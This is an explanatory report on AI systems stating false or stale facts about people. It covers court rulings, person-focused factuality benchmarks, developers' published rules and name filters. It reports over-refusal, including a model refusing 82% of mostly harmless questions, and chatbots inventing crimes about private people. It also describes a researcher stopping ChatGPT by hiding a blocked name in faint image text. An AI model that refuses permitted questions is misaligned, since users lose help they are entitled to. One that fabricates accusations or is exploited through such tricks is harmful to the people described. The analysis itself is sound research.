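| Looking the fact up | The assistant takes the date from a reliable page | The search doesn't run, or finds a namesake |
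| Deleting the claim from the draft | The answer leaves out the date | The checking program misses a paraphrase |
| Blocking the name | The assistant gives no answer about the person | Accurate information disappears, for namesakes as well |

The best fix depends on the error. If an answer is out of date, a search can supply the current one. But a false biography of a private man like Holmen shouldn't be replaced with a true one. Fine-tuning the model on facts about his sons would add their details to a system that millions of people use. It would be better to train the model to decline questions about people it knows almost nothing about and to have a separate check delete unsourced accusations, neither of which requires settling what the weights contain.

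No regulator has yet decided either complaint. *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation*, a September 2026 report by Ireland's Data Protection Commission on its supervision of AI, has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object and data minimization, but none devoted to accuracy.

### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A German court has acted faster, under a different law. On 28 May 2026 a regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), ordered Google to stop repeating several false claims from its AI Overviews. The claimants were two related companies, a publishing house that runs the online shop Verlagshaus24 and a publisher of books and magazines under the name GeraMond. Because the GDPR doesn't protect companies, the court applied German rules that protect a business's reputation.

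In January 2026, Google's search box suggested searching for the shop's name with the German word for "scam", and that search produced an Overview that began with "Yes". It described the publisher as known for dubious practices and accused it of luring customers into subscriptions. A second Overview six days later added that the publisher billed people for services such as business listings by citing phone calls that never took place. Both Overviews cited a law firm's warning that was about another business and didn't mention the publishers. This identity mix-up resembles the one in the American suit against Microsoft over two merged documents.

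The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and pointed them to an online form, which they used. A search on 10 February still returned much the same accusations. On 24 February Google asked for more information.

Google argued that it was only acting as a search engine. German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's pages only if it fails to act after someone points out an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to AI Overviews. It found that the Overview contained its own wording, structure and advice, as well as claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated these claims as Google's own statements because Google's system had produced them.

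The court said search engines have this protection because they can't check every page they list and the internet would be hard to use without them. It found that neither reason applied here, since people can search without an Overview and Google can compare a summary with the pages behind it. Protecting Google would also have left the publishers with nobody to sue over the false link, because no website had made it.

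Google's lawyers argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and can follow the links. The judges answered that people aren't normally excused for a statement just because readers could disprove it. They added that an Overview would be of little use if readers had to check every link.

Two features of the ruling would surprise an American plaintiff. The publishers did not have to show that Google was at fault, because German law doesn't require fault for an order to stop. Google also had to show that the seriously damaging factual claims were true, and a few anonymous customer reviews weren't enough. But the court only issued an interim order not to repeat the claims, with a penalty of up to €250,000 for each breach, and the publishers didn't receive damages. Because the publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether Google's duty to check begins only after a complaint.

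The ruling is narrower than some reports suggest. The court accepted that Google can in principle rely on freedom of expression, but gave it less weight because an algorithm produced the opinion and the facts behind it were false. Security Management, an American trade magazine, overstated this when it wrote that AI Overviews have no free speech protection. The court also rejected two of the publishers' requests. One concerned a claim that they worked with a certain debt collector, which they hadn't disproved and which wasn't damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. The other concerned a statement that didn't appear in the Overviews and was at most a conclusion that readers might draw.

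By the time of the hearing, Google's Overviews had changed, and one included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google argued that the problem was over, but the court disagreed because the system could generate the old claims again and Google had not given a binding promise to prevent that. The same objection applies to a chatbot that has merely stopped repeating a false story, so a developer that wants to show it has fixed an error should repeat its tests after each update.

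A person might not be able to win in the same way. The judges noted that the GDPR generally takes precedence over national law where it applies, so someone like Holmen might have to rely on the GDPR instead. But the finding that an Overview is Google's own statement doesn't depend on who the statement is about, so Google would find it harder to blame other websites for an inaccurate summary of a person.

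The ruling isn't final. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported that Google was set to appeal in mid-June. The *Germany* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology rules lists the injunction as in force from 28 May 2026, the day of the ruling.

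## Tests that measure false statements about people

A lawsuit or a complaint to a regulator usually concerns one person and comes after the harm is done. A developer can look for the same errors before release by asking a model about many people and checking the answers. The best-known tests of this kind count right and wrong statements without separating an invented crime from a wrong birthplace, and they mostly cover well-documented people.

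### Checking a biography claim by claim

A biography written by a model often mixes true and false statements, so marking the whole text right or wrong reveals little. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) splits each biography into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information. For example, "Tarrick became mayor in 2019 and resigned in 2026" would be split into "Tarrick became mayor in 2019" and "Tarrick resigned in 2026".

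The researchers asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. Annotators split the answers into claims, and a second group checked each claim against the English Wikipedia. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supported, and a system's score is the average over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58%, InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored 71%.

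These systems are long out of date, but the effect of obscurity is still relevant. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% to 16% as the people became rarer in training text. Perplexity's score fell by half, even though it could have copied from the right Wikipedia page. Its citations did not indicate accuracy either, since they appeared with 36% of supported sentences and 38% of unsupported ones.

*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) still used the same biography task in June 2026. OpenAI reported an error rate of about 1% on FActScore for a version of GPT-5 that could browse the web. That is a large improvement, but it could still leave errors in many biographies. ChatGPT's 2023 biographies contained about 35 claims each. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 30% of biographies of that length contain at least one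 error.

The score also doesn't show how serious an error is. A 35-claim biography of Owen Tarrick with one mistake scores 34/35, or 97%, whether the mistake is his birthplace or an invented bribery charge. Min and colleagues state that they assume every claim has equal weight. Abstaining doesn't lower the score, so a system can raise it by declining to write about obscure people. The researchers therefore recommend publishing the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside the score.

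A model's score also depends on how much it writes. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths. About 94.5% of its claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500. Accuracy fell mainly because the model ran out of facts it knew well and turned to less certain ones, which probably happens within a few sentences for a small-town mayor. Early mistakes did not explain the decline, since the rest of the biography was just as accurate when the researchers put an error in the first sentence.

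Checking each biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version, in which a program finds Wikipedia passages and a second model judges each claim. At its best, it came within two percentage points of the human scores. Zhao and colleagues compared its judgments with those of people who could search the whole internet, and the two agreed on only 70% of 786 claims. The automatic version relied on a single Wikipedia page, and it did poorly on claims such as "the film was directed by Taylor Hackford" when nothing showed which film was meant.

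These results are compatible because mistakes in opposite directions cancel out in an average, although they don't cancel out for the person described. A checker that misjudges three claims in ten could help rank models, but it couldn't reliably determine whether a particular accusation was false. Zhao and colleagues' own checker, which rewrites unsupported claims so that they make sense without context and then searches Google, agreed with people 89% of the time.

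### OpenAI's questions about people

Short questions are easier to mark. PersonQA is OpenAI's set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and OpenAI has published results in its models' safety reports. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) compared three models that reason before they answer. In August, it reported results for two open models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and a new one for o4-mini, all without web browsing.

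| Model | Reported | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| o4-mini | August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 30% | 49% | 21% |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 16% | 53% | 31% |

The last column is the remainder after the two published figures, and it presumably consists mostly of questions that the model declined to answer.

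The newer o3 gave more right answers than o1, but also twice as many wrong ones. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, though it said the cause needed more research. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer counts against it. If each wrong answer cancels c right ones, the models tie when 59 − 33c = 47 − 16c, so o1 is better when c is above 12/17, or about 0.7.

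The two results for o4-mini are hard to reconcile. Its share of wrong answers fell by 12 points in four months, while its share of right answers barely changed. OpenAI may have changed the model or the procedure, but outsiders had little information with which to check. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted in April that OpenAI seemed to have shared no further details of the test.

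OpenAI appears to have since stopped reporting PersonQA, which is absent from the hallucinations section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company instead tested the model on ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, in which users had flagged factual errors. It measured whether the model made any error and whether it repeated the flagged one. GPT-6 Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on both measures.

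These conversations reflect what people really ask better than a fixed quiz does. But users can flag only the errors they notice, and someone who has never heard of Tarrick has no reason to doubt an invented bribery charge. OpenAI also gives no separate result for questions about people, so the newest figures can't show whether its models have become safer on that subject.

### A defamation test before release

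Apertus is a family of fully open language models from a group led by the Swiss universities ETH Zürich and EPFL and the supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, October 2026) describes a test that directly targets the defamation of private people. The test's threat model is an ordinary user who looks up a real person and gets damaging information that is partly false.

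The test has two scenarios. In the first, a two-stage prompt leads the model towards a lawsuit that never existed. A tester might ask who Tarrick is and then how the case against him ended. The second checks whether the model writes a biography with enough correct details to identify a private person but a false account of their life, as ChatGPT did with Arve Hjalmar Holmen.

The testers used English, German, French, Italian and Serbian. They chose Serbian, written in Cyrillic, as a low-resource language, meaning one with relatively little training text. The model almost always rejected the nonexistent lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results for the biographies varied widely between languages and names, but the model refused to write one in the vast majority of cases. Otherwise it added disclaimers or wrote something that a reader couldn't reasonably connect to a real person.

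The results went into a report that informed the decision on whether to release Apertus. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the model's behaviour could improve, but they decided not to block the release because it did better than other commonly used open models. Few developers publish tests of this kind.

The standard was a comparison with competitors, though, much like the description of OpenAI's efforts as "industry-leading", which helped it in the Walters case. That comparison offers little reassurance to someone whose neighbours ask the model about them in Serbian. Serbian was also the exception in the team's test of harmful health advice, which suggests that the model's safety training in general carried over poorly to that language. The team described the defamation results without giving counts, so nobody can use them to measure whether the next version is better.

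A high refusal rate is also ambiguous. On a set of questions that mostly sound harmful but aren't, the smaller Apertus model refused 4% after its first stage of further training and 82% by the end. Some of those questions should be refused, so Xu and colleagues treat only the trend as meaningful. A model that refuses much more often will do well on a defamation test even if it is no better at telling true claims from false ones. Adding questions about well-documented facts to the test, such as a minister's corruption conviction, would show whether the model refuses those too.

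### Missing people and expired answers

Everyone in FActScore's sample had a Wikipedia page, and PersonQA uses publicly available facts. Most people have neither a page nor a public record of their lives, so no answer key exists for them. A tester can still grade a model's accusation against a private person by checking whether any reliable source supports it. If none does, the model should not have made the accusation.

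Identity mix-ups are harder to detect because splitting a text into single claims removes the link showing that they are about the same person. "Owen Tarrick was mayor of Dunmere" is true, and so is "Owen Tarrick went to prison for fraud in 2021" if it refers to an accountant with the same name. A checker that uses only the mayor's Wikipedia page would reject the second claim, but one that searches the whole web could find the accountant's trial and accept it. Searching more widely makes up for Wikipedia's gaps but can hide a mix-up. Each claim needs a detail that distinguishes the two men, as in "Owen Tarrick, the former mayor of Dunmere, went to prison for fraud".

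Answer keys also go out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, took the questions with changing answers from five popular factual tests and looked up the current answers. By July 2025, 24% to 64% of the reference answers to those questions were out of date, depending on the test. One key still listed China, not India, as the most populous country. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving a current answer on 17% to 24% of the questions. The figures are approximate because the automatic search for current answers was right about 90% of the time when people checked it.

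One of the tests, BoolQ, supplies a passage with each question, and many of the passages are old. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B's answers matched present facts slightly more often than they matched the answer key. With the passages, its answers matched the key 12 percentage points more often than they matched present facts. The model therefore gained marks for repeating outdated claims. A developer who used such a test to choose between models could choose the one that gives more outdated answers.

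A correct answer can also become outdated before it is scored. Suppose a tester asks an assistant on 1 March 2026 who the mayor of Dunmere is. The assistant correctly names Tarrick, who resigns the next day. A grader who checks the answer on 10 June finds that Ada Renshaw is mayor and marks it wrong. Broadcasters in the EBU's study faced a similar risk, because they asked about current office-holders and rated the answers afterwards.

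### Scoring 100 answers

Suppose that two models answer the same 100 questions about people. Each right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, a stale answer loses 1 and an invented accusation loses w. The total is then:

score = right − stale − w × invented accusations

| | Right | Stale | Invented accusations | Abstentions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 73 − 3w |
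| Model B | 57 | 3 | 0 | 40 | 54 |

A scores higher on plain accuracy, with 80% against 57%. If the test counts only attempted questions, as FActScore counts only the biographies that a system wrote, B scores higher, with 57 out of 60 (95%) against A's 80 out of 90 (89%). With the weighted score, B is ahead when 54 > 73 − 3w, which requires w to exceed 19/3, or about 6.3. B is therefore better for anyone who thinks that one invented accusation does more harm than about six right answers do good.

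The weight given to stale answers matters much less, because A gives only four more of them than B. Setting that weight to zero raises the tipping point for w only to about 7.7.

The weight also determines when a model should answer. Suppose that a model could state that someone faced criminal charges, and that the statement has probability p of being true. Stating it earns p − w(1 − p) points on average, while abstaining earns nothing, so the statement is worthwhile only if

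p > w / (1 + w)

When w, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, the model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 86% when w is 6.3 and to 95% when w is 20. Plain accuracy sets w at 0, so the threshold is also 0 and guessing never lowers the score. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests. They argue that a few extra tests for invented claims would have little effect while the tests that dominate public rankings keep rewarding guesses.

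These weights are value judgements. No experiment can show that an invented bribery charge is as bad as 6 outdated job titles rather than 60, and a developer could choose whichever weight puts its own model first. Plain accuracy also contains value judgements. It gives an invented crime, an outdated job title and an honest "I don't know" the same score of zero, which is much harder to defend than a weight of 6 or 60. A tester can avoid choosing a weight by publishing the separate counts and the tipping point. Readers who weight accusations above the tipping point can then choose B.

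A test of 100 questions is too small to choose between these two models. With three accusations in 100 independent answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 8.5%. If the other counts stay the same, the tipping point for w could then be as low as 2.2 or as high as about 30.

### What a better test would contain

Every question about a status should have an as-of date, and every reference answer should have a start and an end date. The tester should also record when the model answered. The grader can then mark "Tarrick" correct for 1 March and out of date for 10 June. Timelines of office-holders, such as those Elbadry and colleagues compiled, already contain the necessary dates.

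Evaluators should count stale answers, invented claims, identity mix-ups and abstentions separately, because they need different remedies. They should also label each error by how harmful it is. For example, a stale answer that reports a conviction without saying it was overturned belongs with damaging accusations, not with outdated job titles.

Tests should count unsupported accusations as errors even when the model hedges. *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2025) defines a hallucination as a statement "presented without qualifying language" that an expert judges incoherent, wrong or unverified. This definition suits medical advice, where "this could be a sign of" is often the honest wording, but it would exclude an unsupported accusation that begins with "some reports suggest".

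Definitions like this are a good reason to involve specialists from the start. Norman and colleagues built a set of 64 questions on voting procedures and medical diagnoses, and concluded that error rates aren't valid when experts join only after the data has been created. For claims about people, a court reporter or a defamation lawyer would know that an arrest, a charge and a conviction need separate answers.

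A test should cover people ranging from heads of state to those with almost no public record, with separate results for each level of fame. It should include pairs of people who share a name and questions in several languages. It also needs questions that the model ought to answer, so that a model can't score well by refusing everything.

A tester needs to ask each question many times, because a model can give a different answer every time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. Rare accusations need the most repetitions. If a model invents a charge against Tarrick in 1% of its answers, a tester needs about 300 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Zhao and colleagues' checker cost about seven cents per answer, so checking 300 answers about one person would cost around $20. Doing this for a million people would be expensive, so a developer could first ask a few questions about each person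 and then concentrate on the names for which any accusation appeared. The tester should also vary the wording and ask with search on and off.

Test questions about real private people can harm them. Publishing a question about a named woman's nonexistent lawsuit puts her name next to a false accusation. Other websites may copy the question, and developers may train later models on it. Even an unpublished test can send her name and the accusation to a company she has never dealt with.

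Invented names avoid most of this, as long as the tester checks that they don't belong to anyone. A tester can use them to check whether a model makes up crimes for someone it has no information about, but not whether it mixes true details with false ones, as happened with Holmen. Testing for that requires real people, who should be volunteers. Kalai in effect volunteered when he asked three chatbots for the title of his doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, and every title and year was wrong. Volunteers can also confirm details that no public source contains, though they may be better documented online than most people.

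Norman and colleagues recommend that developers publish questions, code and scores so that others can repeat a test. But a public list of names would expose the volunteers, and a developer could fix only the errors about those people. Norman and colleagues describe a related problem from 2015, when one team submitted 200 models to a public contest, more than all the other entrants combined. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method, the invented names and the questions about public figures, while an independent tester keeps the volunteers' names private and replaces some of them for each new model.

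## Developers' rules, name filters and a policy tested on five questions

Before marking an answer about Owen Tarrick wrong, a tester has to decide what the model should have written. Developers face the same decision, and some publish their rules. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Anthropic publishes a constitution for Claude and the standing instructions that its Claude apps give the model.

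### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI reorganized the Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: being faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand values to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty includes a model being truthful about its uncertainty, and that care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected. A false biography affects its subject, so care gives a model a reason to consider Tarrick even though he isn't part of the conversation.

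Values this broad don't determine whether a model should call Tarrick the mayor, but a new section on context is more practical. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, reports that a model should weigh the usefulness of a memory or file against the risk that it is out of date, misread or wrong for the audience. If a user mentioned "Mayor Tarrick" in a chat in 2025, an assistant shouldn't address a letter to him by that title in December 2026 just because the title is in its memory. The model also must not claim to have stored, deleted or forgotten something unless it knows that it has, so if Tarrick complains in a chat about an invented bribery charge, the assistant shouldn't assure him that it has removed the charge.

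The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has several specific rules that bear on claims about people. OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. For example, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the October 2026 version similar to the older Spec in philosophy and practice, so the 2025 rules are probably still a reasonable guide to OpenAI's approach, though their wording may have changed.

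| Rule in the 2025 version | Who can override it | What it means for a claim about a person |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's privacy | Nobody | Give a mayor's office number but not a personal one, and cite sources for personal data when possible |
| Avoid factual errors | Users and developers, by explicit instruction | When unsure, search, hedge or decline, and leave out uncertain details that aren't essential |
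| Express uncertainty | Users and developers, even by implication | Mention it when information may be out of date |
| No topic is off limits | Users and developers, even by implication | Don't avoid a subject only because it is controversial |

These rules protect Tarrick's real phone number more firmly than they protect him from a false accusation, because people ask models for satire and fiction, and a fixed ban on untrue statements would prevent both. But a narrower fixed rule could cover unsupported accusations that a model presents as fact, without restricting novelists. Mowshowitz reports that the new version puts more emphasis on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws" when it explains what the fixed rules are for. The reference to laws might cover some defamatory statements, but it would protect people unevenly, since a false accusation against someone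 who died last week breaks no American defamation law.

The uncertainty rule has a similar gap. Under it, the model should consider "the potential consequences to the user from relying on a wrong answer", but if a user wrongly believes that Tarrick took bribes, the consequences fall on Tarrick and may not affect the user. OpenAI recognizes this kind of harm elsewhere in the document, where it lists "inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person" among the errors a model may make.

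The same rule ranks possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Even a hedged answer that invents a bribery charge is therefore worse than no answer, which agrees with Jimmy Wales's view of "citation needed". The ranking isn't enough to decide when a model should answer, because whether an answer will be right is uncertain beforehand. The decision also depends on how much worse each outcome is than the next, and the Spec gives only their order.

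Some of the examples also apply well to questions about people. The model should search and give a date when asked for the population of Paraguay, and stating an old census figure as current counts as a violation. When asked who plays for "the giants", it should find out which team the user means unless the context makes that clear. Similarly, it should search and give a date when asked "Who is the mayor of Dunmere?", and when asked "Who is Owen Tarrick?" it should find out which person the user means unless the context makes that clear.

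A published rule describes what a developer wants its models to do, which may differ from what they actually do. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

### Anthropic's constitution and prompts

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Under it, Claude should express no more confidence than the evidence supports, and should weigh privacy and access to information among many other values. A model trained this way may cope better with unforeseen cases. But someone who wants to know how Claude should handle an unconfirmed report of a senator's death has to work it out from general principles, which makes it harder to show that a particular answer broke the rules.

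The published system prompts are more specific. In 2025, those for the Claude 4 models included the current date and the model's cutoff, and told Claude to answer questions about elected officials with its latest information and add that this might have changed. They also told Claude not to agree with or deny users' claims about events after the cutoff. An assistant following this instruction would not have told a user that Nicolás Maduro's capture didn't happen. By early 2026, the prompts also told Claude to search before answering questions about deaths, elections or the current holder of a position.

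The 2025 prompts also stated that Donald Trump had won the 2024 election and was president. This takes almost no effort and corrects the answer to the most common question about an office-holder. But it is a status claim, so someone at Anthropic has to remember to update it, and it doesn't help with questions about Dunmere.

Anthropic also told Claude not to attribute invented quotations to real public figures in persuasive writing. Inventing a quotation means making up a claim that someone said those words, and quotation marks make it look like evidence. The instruction doesn't mention private people or neutral biographies, where an invented quotation could do as much damage, so general rules on honesty have to cover those. Anthropic rewrites its prompts for new models, so later prompts may word these instructions differently.

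### The names that ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, ChatGPT users noticed that it could not write the name "David Mayer". Its answer stopped and an error message appeared. Users soon found other names that did the same. One was Brian Hood, the Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had described as a convicted criminal. Another was Jonathan Turley, an American law professor about whom it had invented a misconduct allegation. A third, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, had made no known complaint. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake. ChatGPT could write his name again within days, but the others were still blocked then.

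ChatGPT behaved as if a separate program was reading each answer as it appeared and stopping it at a listed name. A filter like this leaves the model's weights alone. Developers who reached the same models through OpenAI's programming interface could still get the names, which suggests that the filter was part of ChatGPT only. A correction changes what the system states about a person, whereas the filter only stops it from finishing. The difference is easy to see with Hood, who had been the whistleblower in the bribery case:

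| Request | With a filter on his name | With the false claim corrected |
|---|---|---|
| "Did Brian Hood go to prison?" | An error message | No, he helped to expose the bribery |
| "Who exposed the bribery?" | Stops when it reaches his name | Brian Hood, among others |
| "Summarize this article about another Brian Hood" | An error message | A summary |
| "Did the mayor of Hepburn Shire go to prison?" | May repeat the false claim without his name | No |

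The filter protected Hood from one false statement, but it also removed the true one that reflected well on him. It could still miss the false statement whenever an answer identified him by his job rather than by name.

A name filter blocks everyone with a listed name. David Mayer is a fairly common name, and one David Mayer, a theatre historian who died in 2023, had already spent years dealing with a wanted militant's use of it as an alias. Unexplained blocks also start rumours. Some users decided that David Mayer de Rothschild, an environmentalist from the banking family, had arranged the block, and he had to deny it. People can also use a filter to disrupt the assistant. One researcher put the name in faint text inside a picture, and ChatGPT stopped when it repeated the name in its answer.

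A name filter can still be defensible for a few days. If an assistant is telling thousands of people that a private man murdered his children, the developer can block his name in minutes, while a better fix may take weeks. The block should have an end date and an honest message, such as "ChatGPT is temporarily not answering questions about people with this name". When local law requires OpenAI to remove content, the 2025 Spec similarly requires the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, neither of which an error message explains.

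Little is known about how OpenAI has used name filters since. OpenAI told Max Schrems in 2024 that it could block prompts containing his name. Its release notes from May 2025 to August 2026 don't mention such filters. The 2025 Spec refers to "blocking specific requests" as a system-level precaution against misuse, but it places such measures outside its scope. Someone who reads every published rule about the model may therefore learn nothing about a filter that can override its answers.

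### A candidate policy

Mowshowitz criticizes many of the new Spec's examples because their answers are "overdetermined", meaning that several considerations point the same way. Such examples don't help with hard cases, so the five questions below are meant to be difficult. The policy they test is based on the precedents already described and is not a developer's rulebook.

| Rule | Main precedents | What counts as following it |
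|---|---|---|
| Check a status claim or date it | Answers that named Francis as pope or denied Maduro's capture | A search in this conversation, or the date the status began and the date the model's information ends |
| Take accusations only from a source that the system has opened and that identifies this person | Wikipedia's burden of proof, and the Munich ruling on AI Overviews | The page supports the exact charge, and details besides the name match |
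| Show more restraint towards little-known people | Arve Hjalmar Holmen, and Wikipedia's rules on low-profile people | No unrequested accusations, and no search for wrongdoing out of curiosity |
| Neither assert nor deny a new death before confirmation | Posts that called Charlie Kirk alive, and the false reports about two senators in 2009 | A reliable report that names someone in a position to know |
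| Keep a confirmed error corrected | The repeated complaints by Robby Starbuck and James Keene | A check for that claim in any wording, with new tests after each update |

The second rule needs a standard for identification. Suppose 20 men in a country share a name, a court has convicted one of them of fraud, and a user asks about one of the 20, each equally likely to be the defendant. A report gives the defendant's age, and about one man in 12 is close enough to match it. On average, about 1.6 of the other 19 men will match too, so if the user's man matches, the chance that he is the defendant is only 1/(1 + 19/12), or 39%. If the report also gives a county where one man in 50 lives, and he matches that too, the expected number of other matches falls to 19/600, or 0.03, and the chance rises to 97%. The true figure may be lower because real details are often related, as when relatives share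 both a name and a town. Still, two or three good matching details are usually enough to identify someone, though one rarely is.

The rules apply to what a model asserts and don't require it to verify what users say about their own lives. If someone writes that their mother died this morning and asks for help with a death notice, the assistant should help without looking for confirmation.

### Is this 93-year-old actor alive?

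The assistant should search, regardless of what it learned in training. A man of 93 is much more likely to die within a year than a man of 85, whose chance is 9.3%, and the user may be asking because of a recent report. Even the age is doubtful evidence that the actor is alive, since the user may have subtracted his birth year from 2026 without knowing whether he was still living.

If a reliable report confirms the death, the assistant should give the date and the source. It should also check that the obituary mentions the actor's films, because a namesake of that age may well have died too. If it finds a recent interview instead, a good answer is "He gave an interview in October 2026, and I found no report of his death since". "Yes, he's alive" is slightly stronger than any search can support, though the difference hardly matters if the interview was last week.

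Without search, the assistant can write "I have no record of his death, but my information ends in January 2026". It should then presume he is alive, and not repeat an old rumour about his private life on the assumption that he has probably died.

### Who is president after a coup?

In an invented republic, soldiers occupy the state broadcaster at dawn, and General Dovrin announces that he has removed President Sorell. At noon a user asks who the president is. An assistant that answers from its weights will name Sorell, while one that searches may find the announcement and name Dovrin. Either way, the assistant takes a side in a dispute over who holds the office, and if it names Sorell, it also hides the dispute.

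The rule on status claims requires a search, but the answer should name both claimants: "As of noon on 5 December, General Dovrin claims to have removed President Sorell, who won the 2023 election. Sorell's office says she is still president." The assistant should also say who recognizes each of them, if it finds this. A voice assistant with room for only a few words can reply, "That's been disputed since this morning's coup."

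The time in the answer matters because the coup may fail by evening. If the user returns at eight o'clock, the assistant has to search again instead of relying on what it wrote at noon. It also has to account for the coup when the user next asks about the subject in a different way, which ChatGPT failed to do after Maduro's capture.

Older pages could also mislead the assistant. Most pages about the presidency will name Sorell for years to come, and many will be more detailed and better sourced than anything published that morning. The search should favour reports from the past few hours, and the assistant should treat older pages as evidence of who held office before.

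### Was this man convicted?

The man is the other Owen Tarrick, the accountant. A court convicted him of fraud in 2021, but an appeal court overturned the conviction in the autumn of 2026. Answering "No" would be false, and answering "Yes" would be literally true but would leave almost every reader with a false belief. The right answer gives both the conviction and its reversal in one sentence.

A conviction is a lasting fact, but whether it still stands is a status claim, so whenever the assistant finds a conviction, it should search again for an appeal, a pardon or a retrial before it answers. The first search probably won't be enough, because a trial usually produces more coverage than an appeal that reverses the verdict. The assistant should also report the appeal court's decision accurately. "Overturned" doesn't always mean that the court found the defendant innocent, since a court may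 overturn a conviction because a judge misdirected the jury, and a new trial may follow.

If the user asks only "Who is Owen Tarrick, the accountant?", the answer should usually leave the case out, because he is a private person whose conviction no longer stands. An answer about a minister whose trial brought down a government should usually mention the trial, since it is a large part of why people know the minister's name.

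The policy is too strict for an assistant that can't search, because such an assistant has no way to confirm even a prime minister's famous conviction. An exception seems right when a user asks directly about a prominent person's widely reported conviction. The assistant can give the conviction with its date and explain that it can't check for a later appeal. Models make fewer errors about facts that appear often in their training text, so the risk of inventing a conviction is small in these cases. The risk is much higher for the accountant, so the assistant should decline in his case.

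### What has my neighbour done?

This question implies that the neighbour has done something wrong. A model that completes likely text may supply an offence, as ChatGPT did even though Holmen only asked who he was. Most neighbours have no public record, so most answers that mention a crime will be wrong or about someone else.

The assistant can first ask what happened, because the user usually has a problem it can help with. It shouldn't begin by searching for the neighbour's name with words such as "arrest". A user disturbed by loud music needs the local noise rules, while one who has been threatened needs the police and perhaps advice on a court order. Someone with a safety concern may also have a right to consult an official register, and the assistant can explain how. An official register also identifies people more reliably than a web search.

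A language model that avoids unsupported accusations shouldn't vouch for people without evidence either. If it says "Your neighbour has no criminal record" without evidence, a user who relies on that could come to harm. It can accurately say "I can't tell you whether this person has a record" instead.

If the user pastes in a newspaper article that names the neighbour, the assistant can summarize it. The article may be about someone else with the same name, so the summary should include only what the newspaper reported about the man it describes. An assistant with a memory may also know that the user suspects the neighbour of theft. Under the new Spec's guidance on context, it should separate what users have told it from what it has inferred. In a letter to the residents' association, the assistant should include the suspicion only if the user wants it there, and should present it as the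 user's own allegation.

### A user says that a senator died an hour ago

The assistant should search at once, without deciding in advance whether the user is right. If it finds a report that quotes the senator's family or office, it can state that the senator has died and name the source. Articles that all cite one anonymous post don't confirm the death, however many there are.

If the assistant searches and finds nothing, the news may still be true, because an hour-old report can be missing from the search index. The assistant can reply "I found no confirmation as of 3.10 p.m., so I can't say whether this is true". It should not call the report a hoax, add that the senator is "still alive", suggest reasons for the user's supposed confusion, or begin its next answer with "the late senator". The 2025 Spec's section on flattery requires the facts in an answer to stay the same however the user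 phrases a question. The user's statement is a good reason to search, but the assistant can't pass it on to others as a source.

A user might ask an assistant with access to their accounts to post a message of condolence for a senator. If the senator is alive, a public message is harder to correct than a wrong sentence in a private chat, so the assistant can write a draft and hold it until a reliable report confirms the death. KIberblick describes a similar example in the new Spec, in which an agent pays bills automatically but asks the user first when the bank details have changed.

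If the report proves false, the fifth rule takes over, and the assistant's developer should record both the report and its retraction.

### Too many caveats

People dislike answers full of warnings, and developers try to reduce them. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that an update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". A policy of adding "this may have changed" to every sentence about a person would annoy users, who would soon stop reading the warnings.

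This policy needs fewer caveats than it seems to. A successful search removes the need for one, and lasting facts such as a birthplace don't need one. Where uncertainty remains, the answer should give a date or name what the system couldn't check, rather than say "I may be wrong", so that readers know what to look up.

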